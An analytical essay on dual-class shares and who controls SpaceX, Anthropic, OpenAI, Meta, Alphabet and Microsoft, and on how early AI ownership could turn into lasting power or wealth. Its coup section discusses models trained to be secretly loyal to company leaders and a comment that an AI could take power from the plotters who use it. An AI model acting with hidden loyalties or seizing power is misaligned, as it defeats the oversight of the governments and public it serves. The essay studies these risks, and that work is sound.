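# Ownership and voting control of transformative AI companies, and proposals to spread it by redistributing shares

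## How shares, votes and board seats divide control of a company

Founders, first employees and early investors own large parts of the companies that build the most advanced AI, and some founders hold shares with extra votes. If AI transforms the economy, those holdings could make a few people extremely rich and give them lasting influence over everyone else. Some people want founders to keep that control, while others want to spread the shares by selling them around the world, persuading early holders to give them away, or compelling transfers through law. Each position depends on what company law allows shareholders to do.

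Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). His more detailed definition includes systems that could do the tasks that account for most full-time jobs, or for over half of world wages, unaided and at about the cost of human labour. The standard is loose, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what change "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution would look like.

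### What a share gives its owner

A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it normally carries both a claim on money and a vote. According to EBSCO's reference entry *Common Stock*, ordinary shareholders recover their investment in a liquidation only after creditors and the holders of preferred shares, a class with priority over ordinary shares. Shareholders also can't demand a yearly payment. In Delaware, the American state where most large companies incorporate, the directors decide whether to pay a dividend, under the stock rules that begin with the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*. A holder's economic stake is the fraction of profits and sale value that the shares bring. Someone with 50 of 1,000 identical shares gets 5% of any dividend, and 5% of the price if somebody buys the company.

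Shareholders vote on only a few questions. Under the Delaware Code (*§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections after it), they elect directors at an annual meeting, and each share carries one vote unless the charter, the company's founding document, sets a different rule. They may also vote on mergers, according to the SEC, the American securities regulator, and they ordinarily vote on changes to the charter. They do not manage the company day to day, according to the online law textbook Open Casebook, so they do not hire engineers or decide when a product is ready.

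Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company or directs those who manage it. By default, it acts by a majority vote of the directors present. The board usually appoints the chief executive, and at an AI company it can decide how much to spend on computing power and whether to release a model. Directors owe the company and its shareholders loyalty and care. As long as they meet those duties, Delaware defers to their business judgment, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

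Votes give shareholders control indirectly, through the election of directors, and not in proportion to the votes they hold. Delaware's default is plurality voting, in which the candidates with the most votes fill the available seats, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 216* describes. A holder with 51% of the votes can therefore fill every board seat, even if one other holder has the remaining 49%. A company's charter can reduce this imbalance by allowing cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes on one candidate.

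### One start-up through three funding rounds

Early stakeholders own so much of a company because they got their shares when it was worth little. Suppose an AI start-up has 10 million shares. The founder keeps 8.4 million and the first employees get 1.6 million, all for almost no money, because the company has no product yet and may well fail. It then sells new shares three times: 2 million at $1 each, 4 million at $10 and 4 million at $100.

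| Economic stake | At founding | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 84% | 70% | 52.5% | 42% |
| First employees | 16% | 13.3% | 10% | 8% |
| Round 1 investors | – | 16.7% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Round 2 investors | – | – | 25% | 20% |
| Round 3 investors | – | – | – | 20% |
| Shares in existence | 10 million | 12 million | 16 million | 20 million |
| Company's value at the round's price | – | $12 million | $160 million | $2 billion |

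The percentages in the table fall because the company keeps issuing new shares to other people, which investors call dilution. Nobody in the table sold any shares. The founder's stake halves over the three rounds, but its value rises from $8.4 million at the first round's price to $840 million at the third's. The first investors end up with 10% of the company for $2 million. The last investors paid $400 million for 20%, so each of their dollars bought a hundredth as much of the company as a first-round dollar did.

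In real funding rounds, investors usually take preferred shares, often with a board seat, and companies set aside more shares for later employees. Directors still set the price of new shares and may issue them up to the number that the charter authorizes, according to the Delaware Code, so a founder who controls the board also has a large say in how much their own stake is diluted.

If every share carries one vote, the founder in this example loses the majority in the third round. The three groups of investors then together hold exactly half the votes, and the founder needs other shareholders' support to win a vote.

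### Shares with extra votes

Now suppose that the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. Such super-voting shares make the company "dual-class". Count all the shares together as 1. A holder with a fraction *f* of them, at *k* votes a share, has *kf* votes, and the others have 1 − *f*. The holder's voting power is therefore

*kf* / (*kf* + 1 − *f*).

For the founder with 42% that is 4.2 / (4.2 + 0.58), or about 88% of the votes.

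The holder has a majority whenever *kf* is larger than 1 − *f*, which means whenever *f* is larger than 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes a share the threshold is one eleventh, about 9.1%. Two law professors, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, check this with a company of 1,000 shares: a controller with 91 ten-vote shares casts 910 votes, and the public, with the other 909 shares, casts 909. At twenty votes a share, the ratio that Lyft and Pinterest chose when they went public, the threshold drops to 4.8%. (For five-vote shares the article prints 18.2%, which looks like a slip. The formula gives 16.7%.)

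Dual-class shares often let a shareholder control a company with a small economic stake. Bebchuk and Kastiel examined the governance documents of 122 dual-class companies that had a controlling holder and belonged to the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, in 2017. In more than 80% of them, the controller could reduce their economic stake below 10% and still be sure of keeping control. Dual-class companies have also become more common. In 2025, 41% of American companies that went public had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter reported in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

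### Why dilution is a weak remedy

If each share carries one vote, a founder who raises as much capital as an AI developer needs quickly loses majority control. After the second round our founder had 52.5% of the votes, and issuing another 5% more shares would have ended the majority.

Ten-vote shares let a founder keep a majority of the votes through much more dilution. Suppose the company issues *n* new one-vote shares for each existing share. The founder keeps *kf* votes while the others now have 1 − *f* + *n*, so the majority lasts until *n* reaches (*k* + 1)*f* − 1. At *f* = 42% and *k* = 10, that is 3.62. The start-up has 20 million shares, so it would have to issue more than 72.4 million new ones. At the third round's price, that means raising over $7.2 billion for a company worth $2 billion. If investors bought a fifth of the enlarged company in each round, ending the majority would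 take seven more rounds. By then the founder's economic stake would have shrunk to about 9%, so dilution would spread the profits long before it ended the founder's majority.

That is the favourable case, in which all the new shares carry a vote. If the company issues non-voting shares instead, no number of them is enough. Some charters fix the controller's share of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel report that the Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company regardless of its economic stake, which fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's plan for going public includes a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, which new issues cannot dilute.

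Selling shares or giving them away also erodes control more slowly than one would expect. Dual-class charters often let the holder convert super-voting shares into ordinary ones when they pass to somebody else, which concentrates the extra votes in whatever the founder keeps. Suppose the founder gives away half of the 42%. If those shares kept their ten votes each, the founder would be left with 44% of the votes. If they converted, the founder would still have 73%. With conversion, the founder could part with about 78% of the holding before losing the majority, so a founder who pledges to give away most of a fortune could do so and still control the company.

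### Control without a majority

So far, a "majority" has meant a majority of all the votes that exist, but most questions at a shareholders' meeting depend only on the shares represented there, in person or through a proxy (someone authorized to vote for the shareholder). Under the default rules in the Delaware Code, a motion passes with a majority of those shares, and the candidates for director with the most votes win.

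Take a holder with a fraction *w* of all votes, who always turns up, and let a fraction *t* of the other votes turn up as well. The holder then casts

*w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)*t*)

of the votes at the meeting. With 30% of the votes and 40% turnout among the rest, that is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.28), or about 52%. The 40% is an assumption to make the arithmetic concrete, and not a measured rate; at 80% turnout the same holder would cast only 35% and would need about 44% of all votes to be sure of winning. The meeting would be valid in either case, since Delaware's default quorum is a majority of the votes and even the emptier meeting has 58% of them present.

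Practitioners use a similar rule of thumb. A guest on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance puts effective control at around 30% of the shares in a company with a single share class. In a 2014 case that Bebchuk and Kastiel cite, a Delaware court found that a holder with only 17% could count as a controller. The test there is practical dominance, which includes the holder's authority as a manager. A controlling holder is therefore a person or group who can decide most shareholder votes or elect most of the board, whether or not they hold half the votes.

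Low turnout does not help such a holder with everything. A merger typically needs a majority of all the target company's outstanding shares, as the official investor glossary *Say-on-pay Vote* notes. Removing a director in the middle of a term requires the same majority by default. Shares that aren't voted therefore count, in effect, as votes against the change. The holder with 30% cannot push a merger through alone. The other shareholders who vote have only 28% between them, so they cannot approve a merger without the holder or remove a director whom the holder wants to keep.

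Low turnout adds to the power of extra votes. If a holder's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the holder needs 4.1% of the company to have 30% of its votes. At 40% turnout, that 30% is a majority of the votes cast.

A controller with so small an economic stake bears little of the loss from a bad decision. Suppose a strategy would lower the company's value by $1 billion but is worth $100 million to the controller personally, either in reputation or, in one of Bebchuk and Kastiel's examples, because it would move the world in a direction the controller favours. A controller who owns 25% would lose $250 million on the shares and has good reason to refuse, but one who owns 5% would lose only $50 million and so gain $50 million overall. The same arithmetic would apply to a founder who accepted lower profits for the sake of safety, so the example is an argument against founder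 control only if the founder's private aims are bad for others.

### Other instruments of control

Companies can separate votes from ownership in several other ways, and they often combine them. Non-voting shares let a company raise money without giving the buyers any say. Snap, which owns Snapchat, sold only non-voting shares when it went public in 2017. A class of shares, or even a single share, can carry the right to elect some or most of the directors regardless of how much its owner has invested, as the super-voting class does in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A staggered board splits the directors into two or three groups that come up for election in different years. With three groups, even a new shareholder with a majority of the votes needs two annual meetings to replace most of the directors, and by default cannot remove the rest early without cause.

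Sunset clauses limit concentrated voting power, as do the caps that some companies place on the votes of any one holder. A sunset clause ends special voting rights after a set time or event, but the trigger can be so remote that the clause hardly matters. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that the founder of the games company Zynga could have sold down to 0.15% of the equity without triggering the company's sunset clause.

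Shareholder agreements are contracts in which shareholders promise to vote together, hand their votes to a trustee or give one person a veto. A Delaware court found that one such agreement, which required a founder's advance approval for a wide range of significant transactions, went beyond what the law then allowed.

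## Who owns and who controls the leading AI companies

Two developers of advanced AI sold shares to the public for the first time in 2026, and the founders of both kept a majority of the votes. SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, went public in June with Musk holding most of its super-voting shares. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed on 19 November. It has one special share that always carries more votes than the public's shares combined, and a trust chooses most of its directors. OpenAI remains private, and a nonprofit foundation appoints its board. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, went public long ago, but their founders still control them through their votes. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder.

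### SpaceX

xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. A SpaceX share is therefore a stake in rockets, satellite internet, X and the Grok AI models, and whoever controls SpaceX controls all of them.

SpaceX has Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class B shares, which carry ten. It sold only Class A shares to the public. According to the share counts in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk holds 5.2 billion Class B and 0.85 billion Class A shares, or about 46% of the 13.1 billion shares in existence after the offering.

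Musk keeps 1.3 billion of his Class B shares only if SpaceX meets performance targets and other conditions. Semafor describes an award of a billion shares that depends on a colony of a million people on Mars. Without the conditional shares, his stake was about 42% just before the offering and is about 40% after it. The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) also gave the 42% figure in April. But Musk can already vote the conditional shares, which carry 13 billion votes, a fifth of the total, and he would have those votes even if the Mars colony were never built.

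Published figures for Musk's voting power in SpaceX range from 79% to 85%, and most can be reconciled. Later versions of the filing have superseded the 79% figure, which The Next Web reported in April. The filing's table of large shareholders gives him 85.1% before the offering and 84.4% after it, but both figures include 350 million Class B shares that he could acquire by exercising options. The filing's cover gives 82.4% after the offering, because it excludes the options and uses a slightly different count of existing shares. Fortune (2026) reported the 82.4%, which is the best figure for his voting power on the day of listing.

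On a like-for-like basis, SpaceX's sale of $75 billion of new shares reduced Musk's share of the votes from 85.1% to 84.4%. The buyers got 4.2% of the company and 0.9% of the votes.

Musk's 91.6% of the Class B shares would give him control of the board even without his majority of the overall vote. Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the current eight. All shareholders together elect the other three, and Musk has most of those votes too. Removing him as director, chairman or chief executive also requires a majority of the Class B votes.

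Even if SpaceX issued every Class A share that its charter now allows, Musk would still have 57% of the votes. To outvote him, other people would need about 41.7 billion new Class A shares, which would cost them $5.6 trillion at the offer price. SpaceX would have to change its charter to issue that many, and Musk would have a decisive say in any change.

Musk could sell much of his stake without losing control. Class B shares become Class A shares on most transfers. If he sold all his Class A shares first and then started selling his Class B shares, he would keep a majority of all votes until his stake fell to about 12% of the company. Below that, other shareholders could outvote him, but he would still elect five of the eight directors as long as he held more than half of the Class B shares. Other people own only 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could elect most of the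 board, and block his own removal, with 3.7% of the company and 22% of the votes. If he had ten-vote shares but no separate right to elect directors, he would need at least 9.1% of the company, by the formula above.

Musk's extra votes can also outlast him. Class B shares keep their ten votes each when they pass to family members, to certain trusts and nonprofits, or under some kinds of estate planning. SpaceX may issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. The prospectus gives no expiry date for the extra votes. In a June letter to the company, CII (2026), an American association of pension funds and other large investors, objected that Class B holders can elect 51% of the directors as long as a single Class B share exists. It expected public shareholders to have little or no voice even as their economic stake grew.

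SpaceX has also made it hard for other shareholders to object. To put a proposal to a vote, they must have owned at least $1 million of shares, or 3% of the total, for six months, and they must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so nobody can meet that last condition without soliciting him. Musk can pass an ordinary resolution without a meeting, because the charter lets shareholders with enough votes act by written consent without notifying the rest.

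SpaceX also limits how its shareholders can sue. They must go to the Texas Business Court or, if that court declines the case, to binding arbitration in Houston. If more than three claims about the same conduct go to arbitration within three years, all but the first must wait. Shareholders need a minimum stake to sue on the company's behalf. SpaceX has also given up its claim to certain business opportunities that its directors come across, unless an opportunity is offered to a director expressly in that role. This matters because SpaceX's chairman also runs Tesla.

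These rules did not deter buyers. The shares sold at $135, which valued SpaceX at about $1.77 trillion. According to the newsletter Memorandum, they opened above $150 and closed the first day at $160.95, which works out at about $2.1 trillion. Both valuations count only existing shares, including Musk's conditional ones. A fully diluted valuation would also count shares that could be issued under options and similar rights. Musk's 350 million options alone would add $47 billion at the offer price.

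### Anthropic

At SpaceX, one class of shares gives Musk a claim on profits, votes and the power to elect directors. Anthropic divides these rights among different holders and has five classes of shares. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. The table draws on the outline in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and the longer description in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

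| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (a single share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | No |

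Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the charter gives the Class F share however many votes make up 50.1% of the total in each shareholder vote. It always carries slightly more votes than all the Class A shares combined. The founders' published stakes imply about 7.5 billion Class A shares, so the Class F share carries about 7.5 billion votes. Issuing new shares cannot dilute its voting power, because if Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, the Class F share would carry about 15 billion votes.

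Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair of the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

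Some decisions need more than a majority. If the members can't reach a majority, the Class F vote generally follows the split among the Class A votes, according to Libnanews. A deadlock among the founders would therefore leave the decision to the other shareholders, which gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences first.

The number of founders needed for a majority, currently four, also falls as founders leave, to three out of five and then to two out of three. If the same rule applies to whoever remains, two people could end up casting 50.1% of the votes without triggering the sunset clause.

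The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. According to figures in Financial Express, each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering and still has around 240 million Class A shares, including options and share awards. That is 3.2% of the class each, or about 22% together. Their stake in the whole company is lower because Class N shares also have a claim on profits. If there were as many Class N as Class A shares, for example, it would be about 11%.

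Each founder's own shares carry another 1.6% of the votes. If all seven founders vote the same way, they cast about 61%, but they don't have to vote their own shares the way Founder LLC votes.

The founders' Class F vote does not depend on their economic stake, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, so they could give away the 80% of their equity that they have pledged to charity without losing any of that vote. They may also keep some of the ordinary votes attached to donated shares. Dario Amodei, for example, has irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million Class A shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts.

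The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up in 2023, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. It does this through its Class T share, which has no vote on ordinary questions. The Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, whose background is in global health. Shareholders elect the remaining directors, and Founder LLC has the deciding vote in those elections.

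The Trust doesn't run Anthropic or set its strategy. But the directors it chooses have the board's usual powers, so it could in principle install a majority that would replace Dario Amodei as chief executive. At SpaceX, only Musk has that power over his own position. A sale of Anthropic would ordinarily need approval from both the board and the shareholders, as Delaware law requires for mergers. The Trust's directors could block it, and so could four founders.

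In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, so employees could decide a dispute between the founders and the Trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged nothing have hardly any say. On this reading, the Trust's check on the founders is real if they have lost their employees' confidence but much weaker otherwise. Mowshowitz also doubts that the Trust would act on safety, because he thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance.

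The sunset clause starts a 450-day transition if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. At the end of the transition, nearly 18 months after the departure that brought the number below three, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares for nothing. A few other events, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement, but it has no expiry date and doesn't end if the founders' economic stake falls. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and certainly past the point when the company itself expects AI to have changed everything.

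Even then, public shareholders would not control the board, because the Trust would keep its right to choose most of the directors. The Trust would also have more power than before, since the employees' votes expire along with the founders'. Class A holders would decide general questions and elect the other directors. They could replace those directors only gradually, because the board would then switch to staggered three-year terms, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

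The Trust's power over the board currently makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, just as Musk's votes make SpaceX one. Such companies may skip some of the exchange's requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's, which spreads it over a group. Unlike Musk, who can decide alone, Dario Amodei needs three other people to agree with him. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because the seven members of the group left OpenAI together in 2020, have stayed together since, and include two siblings. Their vote can stop one member's bad idea, but it will do little about a mistake that they all make.

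Valuations of Anthropic also measure different things. Investors in its last private round, in May 2026, valued it at $965 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. The company left the offer price blank in the prospectus it published on 26 October, and the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion reported in the press at the time was an estimate of what it might be worth when it listed. Neither figure is based on the offer price or the opening price.

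### OpenAI

In June, Fortune expected OpenAI to go public soon after SpaceX, but OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027 at the earliest. Its present structure dates from a recapitalization completed in October 2025. Before that, a nonprofit controlled a for-profit subsidiary with unusual limits on what investors could earn. The recapitalization turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

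OpenAI announced at the time that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. Current and former employees and other investors would hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant entitling it to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Sam Altman, the chief executive and a co-founder, received no shares in the reorganization.

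The Foundation has a special right to appoint all the company's directors and remove them at any time, so Microsoft's slightly larger stake does not give it control of the board. New shares issued since October 2025 would have diluted both stakes, but dilution does not affect the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

It is unclear how far the Foundation acts as a separate check, because nearly the same people sat on both boards at the start. A nonprofit board made up of the company's own directors is unlikely to dismiss them. Altman's influence doesn't rest on votes of his own, and the directors can in principle end it.

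### Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft

Meta and Alphabet use the older method of issuing some shares that carry ten votes each. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of Meta's votes with about 13% of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half of Alphabet's votes with a little over a tenth of its shares. Neither has a majority alone, so to win a vote each needs the support of the other or of enough other shareholders. Alphabet also has a large class of non-voting shares, which it can use to pay employees.

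Microsoft has one class of shares, with one vote per share. Its largest shareholders are the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, which each hold less than a tenth of the shares on behalf of millions of savers. Bill Gates, a co-founder, owns about 1%. Shareholders with a majority of the votes could replace the whole board at an annual meeting, though they would have to organize to do it.

These companies also own parts of the newer ones, mostly without controlling them. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is the largest example. Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares in Anthropic, according to thezvi. Google is also an investor in SpaceX. Donald Harrison, a Google executive, is a SpaceX director, but he holds one of the five seats that Musk fills with his Class B shares.

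The table sets the arrangements side by side. The figures for SpaceX and Anthropic date from their 2026 listings and the rest from 2025.

| Company | Early holders' economic stake | Their voting power | Who elects the board | What ends the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Musk: about 46%, or 40% without conditional shares | 82.4% | Musk: five of eight seats through Class B, the rest through his overall majority | Transfer or conversion of the Class B shares; no set date |
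| Anthropic | Seven founders: about 22% of Class A, less of the whole company | 50.1% through Class F; about 61% with their own shares | The Trust elects most directors; shareholders, led by Founder LLC, elect the rest | Fewer than three founders for 90 days, then a 450-day transition; the Trust's rights continue |
| OpenAI | Foundation: about 26%; Microsoft: about 27% | The Foundation's power over the board does not depend on its stake | The Foundation | No end date announced |
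| Meta | Zuckerberg: about 13% | About 61% | Zuckerberg | Sale or conversion of his ten-vote shares |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin: a little over 10% together | Just over 50% together | Page and Brin, if they agree | Sale or conversion of their ten-vote shares |
| Microsoft | Gates: about 1% | The same as his stake | Shareholders at large | No special arrangement to end |

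## The case that early ownership could become lasting power

A founder who controls an AI company today has power over its products, spending and staff. People who worry about early ownership think it could eventually give a few founders and investors power over everyone else, in two ways. First, a controlling shareholder decides who directs the company's AI systems, and those systems could replace the employees, officials and soldiers who can refuse orders today. Second, early stakeholders could become so rich that they no longer need anyone else's work, and governments could come to depend on them more than on voters. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

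### From votes to command of AI systems

A controlling shareholder can choose the chief executive through the board, and the chief executive can decide who uses the company's strongest models and what the company trains them to do. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by Hadshar (2025) for the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that companies already use some models that they haven't released to the public. But this argument depends on formal authority also being practical authority. An engineer with access to a model's training could have more influence over it than a shareholder with half the votes, and a government could take the most important decisions out of the company's hands.

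A person can direct an AI company without owning shares in it, as Sam Altman's position at OpenAI shows. Shares with extra votes mainly make a founder hard to remove, as with Musk at SpaceX.

Anyone who wanted to seize power has so far needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep working, and enough of the public to go along with it. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because AI systems could replace these helpers. Other large undertakings also depend on people's cooperation. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Whoever runs such an organization has to persuade its staff that the work is at least acceptable, but would not have to persuade AI systems that their developers had trained to obey.

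The danger to a government therefore depends on whom its AI systems obey. An army might openly train them to follow a head of state instead of the law. A developer might also make its models secretly loyal to the company's leaders, and customers in the government and army might not notice. Share ownership matters most in the second case, because a founder whom nobody can dismiss is well placed to demand such loyalty.

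This scenario depends on several uncertain assumptions. AI would have to become good enough to replace most of the people involved, and forecasts of that vary widely with the wording of the question. In a survey cited by 80,000 Hours, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every human task by 2047, but they didn't give the same odds to every occupation being automated until 2116. Armies would have to adopt autonomous systems without adequate safeguards, perhaps for fear of falling behind a rival. One developer would probably also need a large lead, since competitors with equally good AI could look for hidden loyalties and resist anyone who tried to use them. A developer could gain such a lead if AI systems start to improve AI systems, but that feedback may be weak.

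The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that people who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take that power itself, because they couldn't easily use humans to supervise it at the same time. That risk might deter a careful founder but would do little to stop a reckless one.

Mature democracies almost never have coups, and democracies seldom slide all the way into dictatorship. But if that is because too many people would refuse to take part, the record is a poor guide to a world in which plotters don't need their help.

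Even a successful coup would give its leaders only one country, and 80,000 Hours accepts that they might still be far from controlling everything important. Its illustrative story involves no coup. A fictional company called Apex gets three of the nine seats on a government council that oversees AI. Apex's systems draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what information reaches the other members, so the company's executives get their way. This scenario requires less capable technology than a coup by a robot army, and it is easier to imagine, but it does depend on officials continuing to rely on advice from systems that an interested party built.

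### From AI shares to outsized wealth

Early stakeholders might also gain power without ordering their AI systems to do anything improper. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that AI will make money far more useful to people who already have it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay. Rich people currently struggle to turn money into results, because talented people are scarce, hard to recognize and often unwilling to work for the highest bidder. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX but fell far behind it. An AI that does research can be copied as many times as its owner has computers to run it. Money would then buy talent directly, while most people would lose paid work, their main source of income and bargaining power.

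The Blue Origin example is questionable, because a commenter on the essay denies that SpaceX ever had less money than Blue Origin. Another commenter objects that Google had far more money, data and computers than OpenAI and Anthropic but had still fallen behind them. L Rudolf L agrees that talent often beats money today, but predicts that this will stop once people with money can buy all the talent they want.

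Trammell and Patel work out the economics in more detail in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). Capital is everything productive besides labour, such as factories, computers and robots, and its owners have received between 20% and 40% of all income in rich countries. Their share stayed in that range because capital needed workers to operate it. A carpenter has little use for a third hammer, so as owners accumulated equipment, they earned less on each piece and the workers who used it earned more. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the fortunes of the rich tend to outgrow everyone else's despite this effect. Trammell and Patel think this wasn't true in the past but will become true, because robots that need no operators stay useful however many there are.

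Automation may already have begun to shift income towards owners of capital, though more mildly than this argument predicts. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) report that over forty years, American incomes stagnated in the lower half and rose sharply at the top, while labour's share of income fell. In the published version of their paper (2022), they argue that automation benefits owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers. This supports the claim that owners would gain, but not that they would gain as much as the argument predicts, because automation so far has replaced people in some tasks and left them many others.

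The economist Brian Albrecht doubts the extreme version of this argument in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel. He finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise, but thinks it could settle at 60% or 70%. It would reach 100% only if AI were a perfect substitute for people at every task in the economy, or if capital kept accumulating without limit. Unlimited accumulation requires that new capital always earn enough to replace what wears out and still pay savers for waiting, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 3% to 5% a year. A shortage of land or energy could push returns below that. Rapid progress also makes last year's AI hardware obsolete, so investors would need higher returns to cover its lost value.

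Albrecht's objection weakens the claim that wages will become negligible more than the claim about early stakeholders. Even if workers still get 30% or 40% of all income, a fortune can outgrow others if its owner earns a higher return and saves more of it. Wages would slow this down, though, because workers could save part of them and buy capital.

Early stakeholders would enter this economy with assets that are productive in it. Trammell and Patel measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and a cheap house does not help build robots or run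 AI models.

Companies also tend to grow fastest while they are private and only founders, employees and large investors can own them. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel could still cite xAI as a company closed to ordinary savers. SpaceX and Anthropic listed in 2026, so anyone with a brokerage account can now buy shares in either. Savers who buy now will earn the same return as the founders from then on, but they have missed the earlier growth.

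### How quickly a small share could grow

If everyone earned the same return and saved the same fraction of it, relative wealth would stay the same. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* takes L Rudolf L's argument to be that everybody would have an equally good AI adviser, so every fortune would grow at the same rate. A group with 0.1% of the world's wealth would keep 0.1%, and people who began with nothing would stay at the bottom. Trammell and Patel instead expect inequality to grow, because the rich tend to save more than others and have access to better investments.

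Consider a group with that 0.1%. A commenter on L Rudolf L's essay puts world wealth at $500 trillion, which would give the group $500 billion. Musk's SpaceX shares were worth more than that at the offer price, at about $640 billion even without the conditional ones. Now suppose that the group's wealth grows 15% a year relative to everyone else's. If other people's wealth grows 5%, for example, the group's grows 20.75%. Write *s* for the group's initial fraction of world wealth and *g* for its yearly gain on everyone else. After *t* years, the ratio of its wealth to theirs is

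*s* / (1 − *s*) × (1 + *g*)^*t*.

The group owns half of world wealth when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) / ln(1 + *g*) years. For *s* = 0.001 and *g* = 0.15, that is ln 999 / ln 1.15, or about 49 years. Hardly anyone would notice for a long time, because the group would have only 0.4% of world wealth after ten years, 1.6% after twenty and 6% after thirty. After forty years it would have 21%.

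The result depends heavily on the 15%, which is an assumption. The table shows how many years the group would take to own half of world wealth, and how spending, taxes and heirs each lengthen that time.

| What happens to the group's wealth | 15% gap in returns | 5% gap in returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is lost | 49 | 142 |
| It pays 2% of its wealth in extra tax each year | 58 | 242 |
| It spends an extra 5% of its wealth each year | 78 | Never |
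| It loses 40% to inheritance tax and careless heirs every 30 years | 53 | 204 |
| All of these | 131 | Never |

"Extra" in the table means more than other people pay or spend. The figures ignore what the tax revenue would add to everyone else's wealth, which would delay the group further. With a 5% gap, moderately expensive habits are enough to stop the group's share from growing. With a 15% gap, the group would have to give up 13% of its wealth each year for its share to stop growing. Splitting the fortune among heirs wouldn't change the group's total, but more people would own it.

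A one-off redistribution has little effect in this example. If the group lost nine tenths of its wealth on the first day, it would still own half of everything after 66 years instead of 49. Reducing the gap in returns from 15% to 5% would delay that point by more than ninety years. So a policy that transfers shares once, but leaves the former owners with much better investments than everyone else, mostly delays the concentration of wealth.

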